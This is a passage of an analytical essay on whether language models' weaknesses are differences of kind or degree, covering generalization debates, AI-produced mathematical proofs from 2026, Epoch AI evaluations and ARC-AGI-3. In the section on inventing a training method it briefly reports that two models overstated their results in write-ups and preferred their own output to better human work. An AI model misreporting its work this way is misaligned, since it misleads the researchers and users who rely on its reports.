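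But Demski didn't think the weaknesses were fundamental. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so present models might be like parrots, with brains too small to generalize well. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models reached the level of GPT-2 after researchers adjusted the network and trained it on the text more times. Developers had also changed the training method twice in a few years. A model that imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human feedback raises that limit to what people can recognize as good, and training on checkable problems raises it again to what a program can verify. Demski suspected that the bad proofs came from training models to satisfy the user, which pushed them to produce something when they should have admitted they had failed.

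Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was a much worse model, so matching its performance with a child's amount of data proved little. He also argued that text leaves out most of the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and seldom record their false starts, so a model trained on their papers learns from the results without the search that led to them. This is a good objection to learning by imitation, but it is weaker against training on checkable problems, where the model produces its own false starts and learns from them.

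In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, only more so.

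The comparison is fair about how much practice models need, but it may overstate how broadly human skill transfers. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master who could reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds did no better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random. Human expertise can be narrow too, so researchers need to measure how much further it transfers than a model's.

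### Three results from autumn 2026

Demski's trouble with proofs is out of date. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that although waves may focus intensely for an instant, they focus much less at a typical moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, that its model had proved the conjecture in every dimension.

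The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation constructed for the proof. The model's proof dates from 18 October, and a version in the proof checker Lean followed a day later. People had built the surrounding theory, and outside experts advised OpenAI on how to release the proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that researchers then had to work out their own explanations of the proof.

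The second result compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have efficient shortcuts for the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic published a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published another later that day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n* × *n* table is at least

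exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. Any fixed power *nᵏ* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so this bound eventually overtakes every such power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs seem to compress a computation and then use diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack a closely related question. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's result and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

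The third result has an unusually clear record of where the new idea lay. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps. Under two standard hypotheses, no method could lower those exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the lower exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 percent of the steps.

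Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to a third, determining whether each link in a network belongs to a triangle. That problem amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product matter. Computing those entries one at a time is too slow, and so is computing the whole product by a fast method. Claude's algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 fast method and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Skipping them fails for most fast methods, but it works for Coppersmith's because the algebraic identity it relies on has enough zeros in the right places.

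Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. After Claude found the algorithm, they worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, and derived further consequences. Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

### What a proof shows about the prover

These results refute the claim that models can solve only problems whose answers are already recorded. This holds even though we hear mostly about the successes, because a system without mathematical ability has practically no chance of producing a long proof that passes a checker, however often it tries. An absurd error, by contrast, will turn up even in a capable model if someone searches through a thousand prompts.

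These results are weaker evidence of reliability. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI's agents may not have worked independently, and their individual odds may have been far better. But with a checker to discard the failures, a company can solve a famous problem using a model that nearly always fails at it. A proof is therefore evidence of a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but not of a high pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

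Someone who thinks language models' failures are failures of kind could also say that the models only recombined known methods. The 3SUM algorithm fits this description fairly well, since its main ingredients were more than 40 years old. It would then belong to the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, a term from Demski's debate for everything that follows from what people already know. Yet two experts who knew those ingredients and were looking for something similar had missed the combination.

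Other proofs look less like recombination. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, calls its central construction "completely new", "bizarre" and "some alien craziness". But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Melanie Wood, who found that another OpenAI proof contained ideas very similar to some in the literature, without crediting them.

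Benson-Tilsen had another reply. When a model does something impressive, he wrote, we should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had thought. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland gave this some support when he suggested to Scientific American that some problems are "hard" mainly by reputation, because experts and students stop working on them. But if we explained every success this way, no success could count in favour of the model. By Benson-Tilsen's own definitions, whoever produces a novel idea has originated it, so a model that constructs an equation nobody had written down has originated at least one idea. This does not answer his point about the number of examples. These models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, and nobody has shown that a model could do the same after training on only as much as a student reads.

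### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models can invent a new way of training AI (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their results were compared with those of a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent.

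Epoch compared the models with a method that had worked well enough to publish. Most ideas that researchers try fail, so this human standard is higher than it looks. A fair comparison would give a group of researchers the same task, budget and time, and many of them might also fall well short of the published method. The mathematical proofs are also a selected sample, so comparing the best of them with a single training method exaggerates the contrast between the two fields, though probably not enough to explain all of it.

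In November Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

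Reliance on first attempts is the easiest of these faults to call one of degree, because people can correct it with prompting. OpenAI released the instructions behind one of its successful proofs, and Sutherland told Scientific American that most of them were there to make the model put in the necessary effort. The instructions also had the model divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Reusing existing ideas could likewise be a habit, since first ideas are usually old ones. A poor sense of which findings matter is harder to classify as a fault of degree. Neither more effort nor more agents will help a model that can't tell which of its results is the important one, and a preference for its own work would bias its choice.

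Some of the shortfall may come from the models' unfamiliarity with Epoch. A new employee presumably also needs time to learn what colleagues consider good work, and the models had none. The wide gap between Astra and Fable is some evidence that the remaining failures don't come from something all language models lack.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing problems that are unfamiliar but easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. People could solve every game, but the leading models at the time scored below 1 percent.

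That score measures efficiency, so the models may have won more than one game in a hundred. It is the square of the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the model took. A model that wins with twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the credit. This suits the benchmark's purpose, since somebody who understands a game should not need to try everything, but it makes models that learn slowly hard to distinguish from models that don't learn.

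A near-zero score at release is also weak evidence that a failure will persist. GPT-3 scored zero on Chollet's original grid puzzles and GPT-4o about 5 percent, but by 2026 a modest-sized open model was solving four in five of them. The models in the ARC-AGI-3 launch scores predate the autumn's proofs. Still, the scores show that, as late as that spring, models that could do graduate mathematics were very poor at exploring a simple world that nobody had described to them. Benson-Tilsen and Sutskever would have predicted roughly this result.

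### Where answers can be checked

Andrej Karpathy thinks models do especially well at mathematics and programming because developers can train them on answers that a program can check. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him as writing that "the more a task/job is verifiable", the easier it is to automate. He contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles the silliest questions, with the best coding model it sells, which can reorganize a whole code base in an hour. As he says, part of that contrast is between an old model and a new one, so it is not a good example of unevenness within a single system.

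Lean checks every step of the formal argument, but nothing comparable checks whether the paper is clear, fair to earlier work or even about the same argument, and that is where the faults are. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that a paper by OpenAI's model dwells on routine matters, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the formal Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

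In each case, the same company's models worked on the same problem and did very well at what a program could check, but poorly at what only a reader could judge. The difficulty of the subject doesn't easily explain this, since writing up an argument is normally much easier than finding it.

Checking not only identifies which attempts a model should imitate during training, however. It also lets people who use the model discard the attempts that fail, as in the example of 10,000 attempts. Some of the difference between a sound proof and a muddled paper may therefore come from selection, because the proof we see is the attempt that passed, while the paper may be an ordinary sample of the model's writing.

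Some results also don't fit a simple version of Karpathy's explanation. Models did badly on Epoch's task even though it had a measurable answer, since an experiment shows whether a new training method works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 79 percent of the company's research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users, which sounds easier to test. The tasks may have differed in difficulty. The time and money needed to check an answer probably matter too. Lean can grade a proof step quickly and cheaply, while grading a training method takes a long and expensive experiment, so a model can practise far more often on proofs.

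If that is right, the gap depends on the amount of useful feedback, and more feedback should narrow it. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this so far. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

But Karpathy's explanation of where the weak spots are assumes that models need separate feedback in each field, which is the failure to generalize that Sutskever was complaining about. If learning to check a proof taught a model to check everything else, it would hardly matter which subjects had automatic graders. Whether this failure is a difference of kind depends on how much learning carries over between fields, and some does. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model behind a May 2026 result on how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart was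 a general-purpose reasoner that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

People also need feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only in regular environments where they can learn from the results of their judgements. Chess players and firefighters can do so, but stock pickers mostly can't. This resembles Karpathy's account of models closely enough to suggest a difference of degree, although people seem to need far less feedback to reach a given level. The clearest test would be to provide feedback in a field that has none. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that could grade answers in any subject, but The Decoder notes that nothing concrete had followed. Unless somebody builds one, the persistence claim remains plausible for work that only people can judge.

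### What experts tell one another

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the weakness comes from models' exclusion from the small groups where scientists learn from one another what to take seriously, rather than from feedback. Harry Collins, a sociologist, once sent physicists a competently written paper that attacked the usual method of detecting gravitational waves. They decided not to pursue it. Their reasons, very few of which were written rules, included its style, an author and journal they had never heard of, and its resemblance to other cranky papers against relativity.

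Unwritten knowledge matters in the laboratory too. Early builders of one type of laser followed the published circuit diagram and put a heavy component on the bench, where the long wire leading to it stopped the laser from working. People who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the component just above the electrode, and their lasers could work, even if they didn't know why the short wire mattered.

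Collins and Thorne conclude that models will be unreliable at the frontier of a science, where little has been written yet. They also conclude that models which seem to get cleverer have mostly gained from changes in what people write, or from corrections that developers put in by hand. Their example is an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. ChatGPT failed the altered version in 2023, and models solved it about a year later, after people had discussed it online.

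That may well be what happened with the puzzle, but the second conclusion can't be right in general. Nobody had written a proof of local smoothing in every dimension or a faster algorithm for 3SUM, so models could not have got them from changes in what people wrote. Collins and Thorne wrote that models had reached doctoral level in searching the literature but not in original thought, and the autumn's results contradict this too.

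They made an exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely on procedure that progress means solving set puzzles, limited by time and resources rather than by creativity. They expected machines to contribute there. Mathematicians' agreement about what counts as a proof doesn't put mathematics in this category, because agreeing on how to check an answer doesn't make finding it a matter of patience. Researchers worked patiently on Mulmuley's programme, but the model found its proof by another route.

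Their first conclusion holds up better for judgement than for discovery. According to Axios, OpenAI's researchers used their new model on the remaining Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved, so the choice of target came from the kind of talk among experts that Collins and Thorne describe. The models' failures to credit related work and to recognize which of their findings matter also fit the conclusion, because researchers learn much of how to do both from colleagues.

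Lacking access to these conversations is different from being unable to learn from them. Collins and Thorne themselves can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and picking up understanding as Collins did over 45 years, though they think it would also need a general apprenticeship in physics. People outside the group lack the same access. Srinivasa Ramanujan taught himself mathematics in India largely from books, made major discoveries, and unknowingly rediscovered many published results. He later needed G. H. Hardy's help to put his work into a form other mathematicians could follow.
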